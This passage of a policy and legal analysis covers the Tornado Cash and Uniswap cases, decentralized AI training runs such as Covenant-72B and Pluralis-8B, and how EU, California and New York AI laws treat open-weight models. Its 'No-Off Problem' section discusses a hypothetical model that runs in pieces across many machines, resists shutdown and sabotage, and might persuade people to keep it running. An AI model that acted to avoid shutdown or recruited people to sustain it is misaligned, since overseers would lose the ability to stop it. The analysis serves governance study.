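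The second reading fits the data better for the typical user, but the first fits better for Lazarus, which has no exchange account in its own name to lose. The sanctions put the most pressure on people who cared about obeying the law, which is an uncomfortable result for a sanctions program. A government that wants to make a dangerous tool rare, and can tolerate some use by its most determined enemies, would still find a 68 percent drop worthwhile.

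The code's permanence has also become a problem for its users. On December 6, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported the foundation's warning that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system that Tornado Cash and similar privacy applications depend on. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. The developers of an ordinary service would release a fix, but the core programs of Tornado Cash cannot be fixed without a fork like the one that rescued The DAO's investors, so the foundation urged users to withdraw their money.

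### The convictions of Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living in the Netherlands, in August 2022. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that the programs ran by themselves and that he could not control what strangers did with them. The judges held that Tornado Cash worked exactly as Pertsev and his colleagues had designed it, without effective barriers against criminals, and that they were responsible for that design, including their choice to make it unstoppable.

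Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a Dutch court released him under electronic monitoring to prepare his appeal. No judgment on the appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026.

In New York, federal prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Semenov has not appeared in court. The prosecutors based their case on the two men's conduct as well as the unchangeable programs. They said that the men ran and paid for the website most customers used, promoted the service, and made money from it while knowing that hackers were among the customers. After one very large theft, the men announced a filter to keep out sanctioned users, but according to the indictment they agreed in private chats that it would not work.

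Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case, arguing that a person who never controls customers' money cannot be transmitting it. She refused in September 2024, holding that the statute does not require such control. In May 2025 the government dropped the part of the licensing charge about failing to register but kept the part about knowingly moving money that came from crime.

After a trial of about three weeks, the jury convicted Storm in August 2025 on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the other two charges. The split is hard to interpret because jurors give no reasons. They may have accepted that Storm knew about the dirty money and helped run a business that moved it, but disagreed about whether he meant to help the thieves.

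The case was still unresolved in late 2026. Storm had asked Failla to throw out the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial that October on the two undecided charges. Neither a ruling on his request nor a new verdict appears to have been reported. The government did gain a precedent in September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a similar service called Bitcoin Fog. But Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports findings that prosecutors had brought the case in a proper place and had reliable forensic evidence tying Sterlingov to the service. Neither point is in serious dispute for Storm, who never hid his part in Tornado Cash. Sterlingov is also much easier to prosecute because his service took custody of its customers' money.

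Prosecutors may bring few more cases like Storm's. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges under the same provision against developers of truly decentralized software that never takes custody of users' money. A later administration could reverse this position.

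### A developer who was not liable

Failla had already refused, in a civil case, to hold developers liable for what other people did with their code. The plaintiffs in *Risley v. Uniswap Labs* had lost money on fraudulent tokens bought through Uniswap, a trading protocol on which anyone can list a token. They could not find the people who issued the tokens, so they sued the company that had developed the protocol, its founder and its investors, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.

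In August 2023 Failla dismissed the suit, which she compared to holding the maker of a self-driving car liable because someone used the car to rob a bank. The plaintiffs relied on federal securities law, which covers people who sell securities or solicit their sale, and writing a general-purpose trading program does neither. Uniswap's own contracts worked as intended and could carry out lawful trades, while the harm came from tokens that unknown third parties had created. Failla wrote that the victims had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant", and she thought closing this accountability gap was a job for Congress.

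The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld her decision on the federal claims in February 2025, in a summary order that does not bind later panels. It sent the state-law claims back to her because she had not considered them properly. In March 2026 she dismissed those too, reasoning that providing a platform where fraud can happen is different from substantially helping it.

The difference between Failla's two rulings owes more to the facts than to one case being civil and the other criminal. Nobody showed that Uniswap's developers knew about and assisted the particular frauds. Prosecutors accused Storm of knowing that specific stolen funds were coming in while he kept running the business around the code. Under these two rulings, Ana and Ben would face little legal risk if they published a lending program, destroyed the keys and did nothing more, but much more if they kept the website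 running, took a share of the fees and learned from the news each week whose money was passing through.

The Dutch judgment is worse for Ana and Ben because it holds makers responsible for the design itself. Under that approach, destroying the keys does not end their responsibility, and a court could even count it against them if they knew at the time that criminals were likely to use the program.

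## Decentralized training runs: what has been trained and who controls them

Nobody has yet trained an AI model as hard to stop as Tornado Cash. The largest language model trained in a decentralized run has 72 billion weights. In each of the main runs, a company chose the design and the data, and often ran services the contributors depended on.

### How a run over the internet works

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions would have been slightly better. This is one training step, and a large model needs many thousands. In a data center, thousands of chips each do a share of every step and exchange their results before starting the next. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model this way on 16,384 chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault in one chip can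 hold up all the others, and that the run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours.

Internet connections are roughly a thousand times slower than those in a data center, and volunteers can switch off their machines whenever they like. Contributors therefore have to work alone for longer between exchanges. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the startup Covenant AI did this on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work. Each round went roughly like this:

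1. Every contributor starts with the same copy of the model and a share of the training text.
2. The contributor's machines train that copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. They compare the result with the copy they started from, compress the differences and upload them to online storage.
4. A program called the validator scores the uploads and picks at most 20.
5. Every contributor downloads the chosen updates and applies their average, so everyone has the same new model.

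The run needed a validator because anyone could join and earn money, so some people might try to collect payment without doing the work. The validator compares the model's errors with and without a contributor's update, using small samples of the text the contributor was assigned to train on and of randomly chosen text. An update from someone who did the work should help more on the assigned text, so the validator gives a negative score to any update that helps more on the random text. It also adjusts the updates for size so that no single contributor can dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 contributors sent updates and the validator used 17.

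### Why the updates must be rare and small

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights, so a full update at 4 bytes per weight would be 288 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues assume an upload speed of 110 megabytes per second, at which sending the update would take about 44 minutes. (They write "megabits", but their reported timings are possible only with megabytes.) A training step takes 40 seconds, so a contributor who uploaded a full update after every step would spend less than 2 percent of the time training. Uploading after every 30 steps would raise this to only about 31 percent.

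The software then compresses the changes by dividing them into blocks of 4,096 and sending only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is about 146 times less. This shrinks the upload to 2 gigabytes, which takes 18 seconds. Contributors also download one another's updates, and the whole exchange took 70 seconds on average, leaving about 94.5 percent of the time for training.

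Both tricks make the trained model somewhat worse. The software saves most of what it leaves out of one update and adds it to the next, but the contributors' copies of the model still drift apart while they work alone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from earlier experiments that going from one contributor to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend held, a run with 10,000 contributors would need about six times as much computation as a data center to get the same result.

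### Splitting the model

Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed enough hardware to hold the whole model, which meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Galaxy Research, which studies the cryptocurrency industry, puts the price at upward of $30,000 per chip. Participation was open to anyone who had bought or rented about $240,000 worth of equipment.

Pluralis Research, another startup, lets people take part with a single consumer graphics card. It divided the weights of its Pluralis-8B model into seven stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage, and several machines held the same stage in case one dropped out. A batch of text went through one machine per stage, and the corrections came back the same way. Pluralis compressed the results passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines that held the same stage averaged a small part of their weights in the background. Machines joined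 the run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days without stopping it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and a program scores its answers, is easier to spread out. The startup Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model, QwQ-32B. Contributors' machines generated answers to problems, and a smaller group of machines used the scored answers to adjust the model's weights. Contributors could keep working with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they seldom had to wait for one another.

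### What the startups have trained

The table lists the main runs. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. Epoch AI estimates that training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The other computation figures are calculated with that rule. The percentages are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

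| Run | Size and training | Contributors | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 groups of eight chips | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning only | More than 800 machines | Not comparable | Perhaps worse than QwQ-32B |
| Consilience (begun 2025) | 40 billion weights, 1.2 trillion tokens at the time of testing | Approved contributors | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
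| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70, with up to 20 per round | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, besides Pluralis's own | 3 × 10²² | Training error close to a data-center run |

INTELLECT-1 showed early on that decentralized training worked, but its contributors paused for about eight minutes after every 38 minutes of training. Covenant-72B is more than seven times as large, and its contributors paused for little more than a minute per round. The results for INTELLECT-2 are disputed. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it did worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralized training was the cause.

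Consilience, a model from the startup Nous Research, scored no better than guessing when Lidin and colleagues tested it. The test was a little unfair because the version they used had been trained on only about 6 percent of the roughly 20 trillion tokens Nous planned.

Covenant-72B is the strongest result so far. It slightly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, on MMLU (65.6 percent) after training on just over half as much text, but it did worse on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

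Pluralis tested whether a training run could survive on unreliable home equipment. The run got 63 percent as much training out of its chips as a data center would have, which is good for machines scattered across the internet. In September 2026, Pluralis followed up with a 13-billion-weight model, which Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* calls a systems test. That model was trained on only 62 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as Pluralis-8B.

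Prime Intellect says it trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips in one interconnected cluster. This suggests that even a pioneer of decentralized training found a single cluster more practical for a more ambitious model.

Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished later, did not narrow the gap, since its 5 × 10²³ operations are within the range that Epoch AI had already counted. The computation in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the largest models, and at those rates decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the startups would have to gather far more hardware than anyone has contributed so far.

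For this reason, research suggests that decentralized runs do not yet seriously weaken rules based on computing power. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train the most advanced models, even if the training is spread across many sites. However, Epoch AI expects decentralized runs to limit how small a model these rules can cover. Transformer adds that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make large runs harder to track.

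### Who controlled the runs

The table shows who acted as coordinator in each run, from choosing the data to deciding what happened to the weights.

| Run and company | Data and code | Admission | Money and keys | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Only contributors it approved | Prime Intellect had raised $20 million | Prime Intellect published them |
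| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Anyone could offer computing power | As above | Prime Intellect published them |
| Consilience, Nous Research | Nous, through a program that set the terms of each stage of training | Only approved contributors | Nous had raised $50 million and planned to pay contributors through the Solana blockchain | Published under the name Psyche Foundation |
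| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | Covenant AI | Anyone could register, but the validator chose whose work counted | Bittensor paid contributors in tokens, and three people held the keys to its upgrades | Covenant AI published them |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | Pluralis | Anyone could apply, but a single program, the Authorizer, admitted machines | Pluralis had raised $7.6 million | Divided among the machines, while Pluralis's services saved checkpoints |

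All five runs had a company behind them. When developers call a run "permissionless", they are referring only to the admission column. People could join without knowing anyone at the company, but joining gave them no say over what the other columns cover.

The companies also stepped in when something went wrong. When fewer contributors took part than Covenant AI had expected, it stretched its schedule for how strongly each step should change the weights. When progress stalled later, it reduced the effect of each round's updates. It then trained the finished model on a further 14.8 billion tokens to turn it into a chatbot, without the outside contributors. Galaxy Research reports that when Consilience's errors suddenly jumped, Nous went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. These are small technical decisions, but running a training project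 means making them, and the contributors' machines followed them.

Pluralis-8B had the most decentralized design. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster" and that nobody ever has the full weights. Both statements look too strong. The Authorizer verified each newcomer's software, assigned it to a stage and controlled how fast machines could join. Pluralis also hosted the service that saved checkpoints, and anyone with checkpoints of all seven stages has the model. On one day in May 2026, Pluralis Research's public dashboard for the run showed that Pluralis was operating 92 percent of the computing power and contributors 8 percent. The share may have differed on other days, since contributors came and went, but on that day the run was much closer to a company's own project than its description suggests.

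Pluralis has since removed one central component. In the Pluralis-8B run, programs called trainers passed the data from one stage to the next, and the dashboard listed every active trainer as Pluralis's. For the 13-billion-weight model, contributors' machines passed data directly to one another.

### The dispute over Bittensor

Covenant-72B also depended on Bittensor, a network of many smaller projects called subnets, each with its own task. Bittensor continually issues new tokens, known as emissions, and distributes them among the subnets to pay contributors. Covenant AI ran three subnets, including the one that trained Covenant-72B. A month after Lidin and colleagues published their report, Covenant AI and Bittensor had a public dispute.

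On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled a network that was supposed to have no single controller. Bittensor presents upgrades as the joint decision of three people who hold the keys, but Dare said Steeves controlled the group and made changes at will. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own chat channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell 15 percent within two hours.

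Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets, which he said were not running, and this had reduced their emissions as anyone else's sale would. The amount was under 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a chat channel, because he thought Dare was removing honest criticism. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three keyholders.

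No independent party seems to have established who was right, and both men had money and reputations at stake. The emissions dispute may matter less than the unanswered question about the keys. If a subnet's income depends on the price of its tokens, a large holder can hurt it by selling, without any special powers. The keys matter more because whoever controls upgrades can change the rules for every subnet. The Ooki court never had to settle a similar question about who really controlled that DAO's keys.

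The quarrel also helps show who was essential to the model. Covenant AI said it would continue its decentralized training elsewhere, which it could do because it had the team and the software. Steeves predicted that the episode would lead to the first subnets that "run headless", with no team in charge. Neither side could take back Covenant-72B, since anyone could already download it.

### The No-Off Problem

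*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a kind of training run that would be hard to stop. Alexander Long founded Pluralis and is its chief executive (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*). His paper proposes paying contributors with a share in the model they train, which would bring in much more computing power than volunteers could offer. The shares would be worth something only if people had to pay the network to use the model, so the design must prevent any contributor or group of contributors from assembling the full weights and running the model more cheaply elsewhere.

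The model would then exist only as pieces on many people's machines. A company can switch off its own servers, but this model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most important long-term risk of the approach.

Suppose a network splits a model into seven parts and keeps each part on ten machines in different countries. The model would still work with 60 of the 70 machines offline, as long as the other ten held at least one copy of every part. Stopping it would require taking down all ten machines that hold the same part before a new machine copied it. By contrast, anyone running a copy of an open-weight model can switch that copy off, though nobody can recall all the copies.

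Several things would have to be true for the problem to arise:

- The network can admit machines, coordinate them and run the finished model without any company's servers.
- No single party owns so many of the machines that the model would stop if it withdrew them.
- Users' payments reach contributors without anyone's approval, so contributors who stay continue to earn money after others leave.
- Outsiders cannot sabotage the network.

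Long describes how a government could sabotage a training run it thought was dangerous. If the network only spot-checks contributors' work and fines the cheats it catches, the government could join repeatedly, submit bad updates and pay the fines. This would fail if the network could check all work perfectly with little computation, and cutting communication lines might then be the only option left. Better protection against cheats therefore makes a dangerous run harder to stop. Sabotage would work only during training, since a finished model no longer takes updates.

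The problem is worst if the model can influence people. A model that earns money for its contributors gives them a reason to stay, and one that is also persuasive could recruit more.

None of the runs so far meets these conditions. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published their models, so people can use them without the network. Pluralis-8B is closest in design, but on the day of the dashboard snapshot, Pluralis could probably have crippled the run by withdrawing its own machines. Still, Avraham and colleagues say that the programs on contributors' machines are enough to train a model, and that the Authorizer and similar services help with coordination, trust and monitoring, so a later team might do without those services. Pluralis's researchers are also working on the secrecy that Long's plan requires, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) is about training and using a model jointly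 without ever assembling its full weights.

The danger also depends on whether such a network could train a powerful model. Long points to Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. But electricity is a misleading measure, because Bitcoin's machines cost much less per watt than AI chips. Epoch AI valued Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, enough for roughly one large AI data center. Such a data center could still train a leading model by 2025 standards, so Long's scenario is not absurd, but Bitcoin's size is a poor reason to expect decentralized networks to outgrow the largest companies.

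Long argues that his approach would reduce risk overall because the training data and methods would be public, power would be less concentrated, and no one could take the weights and remove the model's safeguards. The last point is an advantage over open-weight models, but it comes from the same secrecy that makes the model hard to stop, and it helps only if the contributors who vote on changes want the safeguards. Public training data is also a weak guide to how a model will behave. Long has a business interest in the approach, though to his credit, he names its worst risk himself.

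Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B, along with Long's problem, as evidence that AI is becoming harder to govern. These runs are weak examples of training without anyone in charge, because a company was in charge of each. Hu and Rong make a better argument when they say that an AI system can cause problems even if no part of it is fully decentralized, because partial decentralization in several parts adds up. For example, someone could download Covenant-72B and run it on a network of rented machines, paying with cryptocurrency, and Covenant AI could not stop them.

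## AI statutes and open-weight models: who counts as the responsible developer

Anyone can download Covenant-72B and run it without asking Covenant AI, and large companies give away much stronger models on similar terms. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have mostly assigned responsibility for a powerful model to whoever trained or published it. That party is usually easy to find, but once the weights are public, the publisher cannot recall or repair the copies, even if a court orders it to.

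### Whom the laws cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the "provider". A provider is a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, with or without charge.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version of the act in December 2025. She signed a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

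| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Could it be an unincorporated group? | Probably, as an "other body" | Unclear | Yes |
| Training computation | About 10²³ operations for basic duties, more than 10²⁵ for the strictest | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million a year for the strictest duties and for fines | Over $500 million a year for the strictest duties and for fines |
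| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

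New York's law is the clearest about groups. Its definition of "person" includes partnerships, associations and any other nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert". If a DAO's token holders voted to pay for a large training run, New York's attorney general would not need a court to rule, as one did in the Ooki case, that they had formed an association.

SB 53 does not define "person", but it directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors including groups. Judge Orrick had a stronger basis for including a group in the Ooki case because the Commodity Exchange Act lists associations among the persons it covers.

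The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which seems broad enough to cover a group without legal status. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when several parties develop a model together, their coordinator will usually be the provider, although the group itself may be.

No decentralized training run so far has come near the higher thresholds. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is a twentieth of the EU threshold for its strictest duties and less than a hundredth of the American threshold. The model would still probably count as general-purpose in the EU, where the Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough guide.

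The revenue threshold could matter more for a DAO. California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A group with a lot of donated computing power and little income might train a model above 10²⁶ operations. It would then have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but neither law includes a fine it would face for failing to do so. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, but they acknowledged in the bill that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

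Thresholds also miss some capable models because a model's abilities depend partly on how much computation it uses when answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that normally requires 10²⁶ training operations but might require only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each question. Developers could stay below the American threshold this way without hiding anything.

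### Duties that assume the developer still has the weights

In both states, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets third parties use, modify or copy it, so publishing the weights counts. If Amazon, for example, used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its open-weight model Ergo, it would have to publish a report by the time it released the model, with a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk and a way to contact the company. New York also requires large developers to name three contacts for the regulator, so the state should not have to serve them through a website's chat box, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO.

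Several other duties fit open-weight models badly. A large developer must explain how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, but it has nothing left to protect once it publishes them. Developers must report unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but nobody needs authorization to download an open-weight model. They must also report deaths from a loss of control, and the deadline after discovering the incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The publisher of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident that happens on someone else's computer.

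The remaining duties mostly apply before or at release, when the developer can still change its plans. European officials deliberately reached much the same result. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), developers following the EU's voluntary code of practice are to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and user warnings before release, because they can hardly monitor open-weight models afterward.

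The state laws mostly don't cover people who adapt someone else's model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, is less clear because the laws count it toward a model's total computation. But a frontier developer must also have used, or plan to use, the threshold amount of computation themselves, so someone who uses only 10²² operations to adapt a frontier model does not qualify.

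An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The newer bill, SB 53, is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the Assembly's analysis.

### Europe's exemptions for open models

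The AI Act has two exemptions for open-source developers. One covers AI systems, such as apps, released under free and open-source licenses. The Act doesn't apply to these systems unless they are in its high-risk category, do something it prohibits, or belong to a type, such as chatbots, that must tell people they are dealing with AI.

The other exemption covers open general-purpose models. Their providers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the models. Providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

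For a model to qualify as open-source, its provider must publish the weights, describe the model's design, and license the model so that anyone may use, change and share it. In the Commission's view, a model does not qualify if its license forbids commercial use or if the provider charges for it. The provider does not have to release the training data, so "open-source" has a looser meaning here than it does to many programmers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

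The Act's exemption for open-weight models does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. This limit is sensible because publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it, which can replace some of the paperwork, but does not prevent misuse.

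The Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it. The provider of an open-weight model could comply by deleting the download page, but every existing copy would keep working. The Commission would then face an incapacitation gap even though it had found the provider and the provider had obeyed.

### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible

Suppose Ana and Ben, the imaginary programmers from earlier sections, start a nonprofit and use 3 × 10²³ operations to train a model that answers medical questions. They publish the weights for free. Omar, who has never met them, uses 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune the model so that it stops telling people to see a doctor, and sells it inside an app. A customer follows the app's advice and ends up in the hospital.

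Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Here the threshold would be 10²³ operations, and Omar used a thousandth of that, so he is not the modified model's provider. He is still the provider of the app because he sells it under his own name, and his duties will be much heavier if it counts as a high-risk medical product.

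A test based on computation is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger. Özcan and colleagues note that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it at little cost, and cite research in which users weakened them by accident. Few people who do this will use anywhere near a third of the original computation. The test mainly catches companies that have nearly built a new model, and regulators would probably have noticed those companies anyway.

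A different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for the customer. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". A business that builds such software into its own product is liable for that software's defects, so the customer could claim against Omar. Ana and Ben, whose nonprofit gives its model away, are probably not liable under the directive.

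Developers who give away a model's weights to attract customers to a paid version on their own servers would have a weaker claim to the open-source exemption, because a court might see the free release as part of a business. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software if its developer keeps the training data private. A university can therefore feel fairly safe relying on the exemption, but Amazon would be unwise to do so.

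The directive generally excuses manufacturers for defects that arise after they sell a product, but they remain liable for failing to supply safety updates that are within their control. Ana and Ben can post a corrected model but cannot install it on Omar's servers, so they would have a good defense if he ignored it. As with the Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash, people who have given up control may have fewer legal obligations.

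Under the directive, a manufacturer must be a natural or legal person. Unlike the AI Act, the directive does not also cover any "other body". If an unincorporated group had published the medical model commercially, the customer would probably have to sue the group's members or a company behind them, so courts could face the same accountability gap they faced with DAOs.

### Federal law could replace the state laws

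In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a lighter national standard. DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the agencies have to persuade a court or Congress. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

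Congress has been considering replacing state AI rules with federal ones, known as preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious candidates for suspension.

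In September, Stan (2026) reported on a stronger Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it considered unsafe. This could do more about dangerous open-weight models than either state law, because the government would not need to recall a model it had blocked before release.

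Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the elections could also bring a federal standard. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's law is due to take effect in January. SB 53 automatically stops applying wherever federal law preempts it.

Neither state law limits anyone's duties under other laws. New York's RAISE Act does not let private people sue under it, so victims of a dangerous model would have to rely on negligence or product liability law. A large developer could still argue that somebody else caused the harm, as the Act expressly allows, and the publisher of an open-weight model would nearly always have someone else to blame.

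### How a release differs from handing over the keys

The best-known open-weight models come from identifiable companies. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) consists almost entirely of models from established companies such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Volunteers have released models too. EleutherAI, which Lambert lists among the developers that also publish their data and code, began in 2020 as a Discord group and formed a nonprofit in 2023, after it had published several models. But its leading members were public about their work, so a plaintiff could have found someone to sue even before the nonprofit existed.

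A company that publishes a model's weights is partly in the position of bZeroX's founders, whom the CFTC penalized for what they did before handing over their administrator keys. If the company trained the model carelessly or lied about its test results, it is still responsible for that conduct after giving the model away. Evidence should also be easier to get, since a company has employees and records.

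The comparison fails for the recipients. The CFTC could sue the people who received bZeroX's keys as a group because they voted, spent money from a treasury and kept the trading business running. People who download a model from Moonshot AI have no vote on its future, no shared money and no joint business, and most will never hear of one another. They are therefore neither an unincorporated association nor a partnership.

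Ooki DAO had one set of keys, so whoever held them could have stopped the trading. No one has that power over a released model, because each user has complete control over only their own copy. A user could easily obey a court order to delete their copy, but that would not affect anyone else's. The court would need a new defendant for each copy, and would first have to learn that the copy existed.

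Enforcement is still possible in many cases, because many people pay a company to run the most capable models for them. Regulators can order those companies to stop offering a model, much as Judge Orrick ordered Ooki DAO's website taken down. Someone running a smaller model on a home computer would be much harder to find.

Some publishers also run a business around a model they have released, such as a hosted version or paid support, and remain responsible for that business. If prosecutors follow the approach they took with Tornado Cash, a company will face more risk from hosting a model for customers it knows are criminals than from developing and publishing it.

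### Release only after a risk assessment

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers assess a model's risks before deciding how openly to release it, and publish the weights only with credible evidence that they can keep those risks under control. They argue against waiting for a disaster because no one can withdraw a released model. License terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

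The proposal is mainly about how developers and regulators should behave, but it would also give courts a standard for negligence. If careful companies normally tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, a company that skipped the test would have trouble claiming it had taken reasonable care.

The best reply is that one company's caution achieves little if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents one company from freely publishing a model that another considers too dangerous. The reply depends on how quickly open models catch up, which now takes months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude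 Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures compare only publicly available models, and companies may have stronger ones in private. The gap also varies by skill. On hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the level closed models had reached at least half a year earlier.

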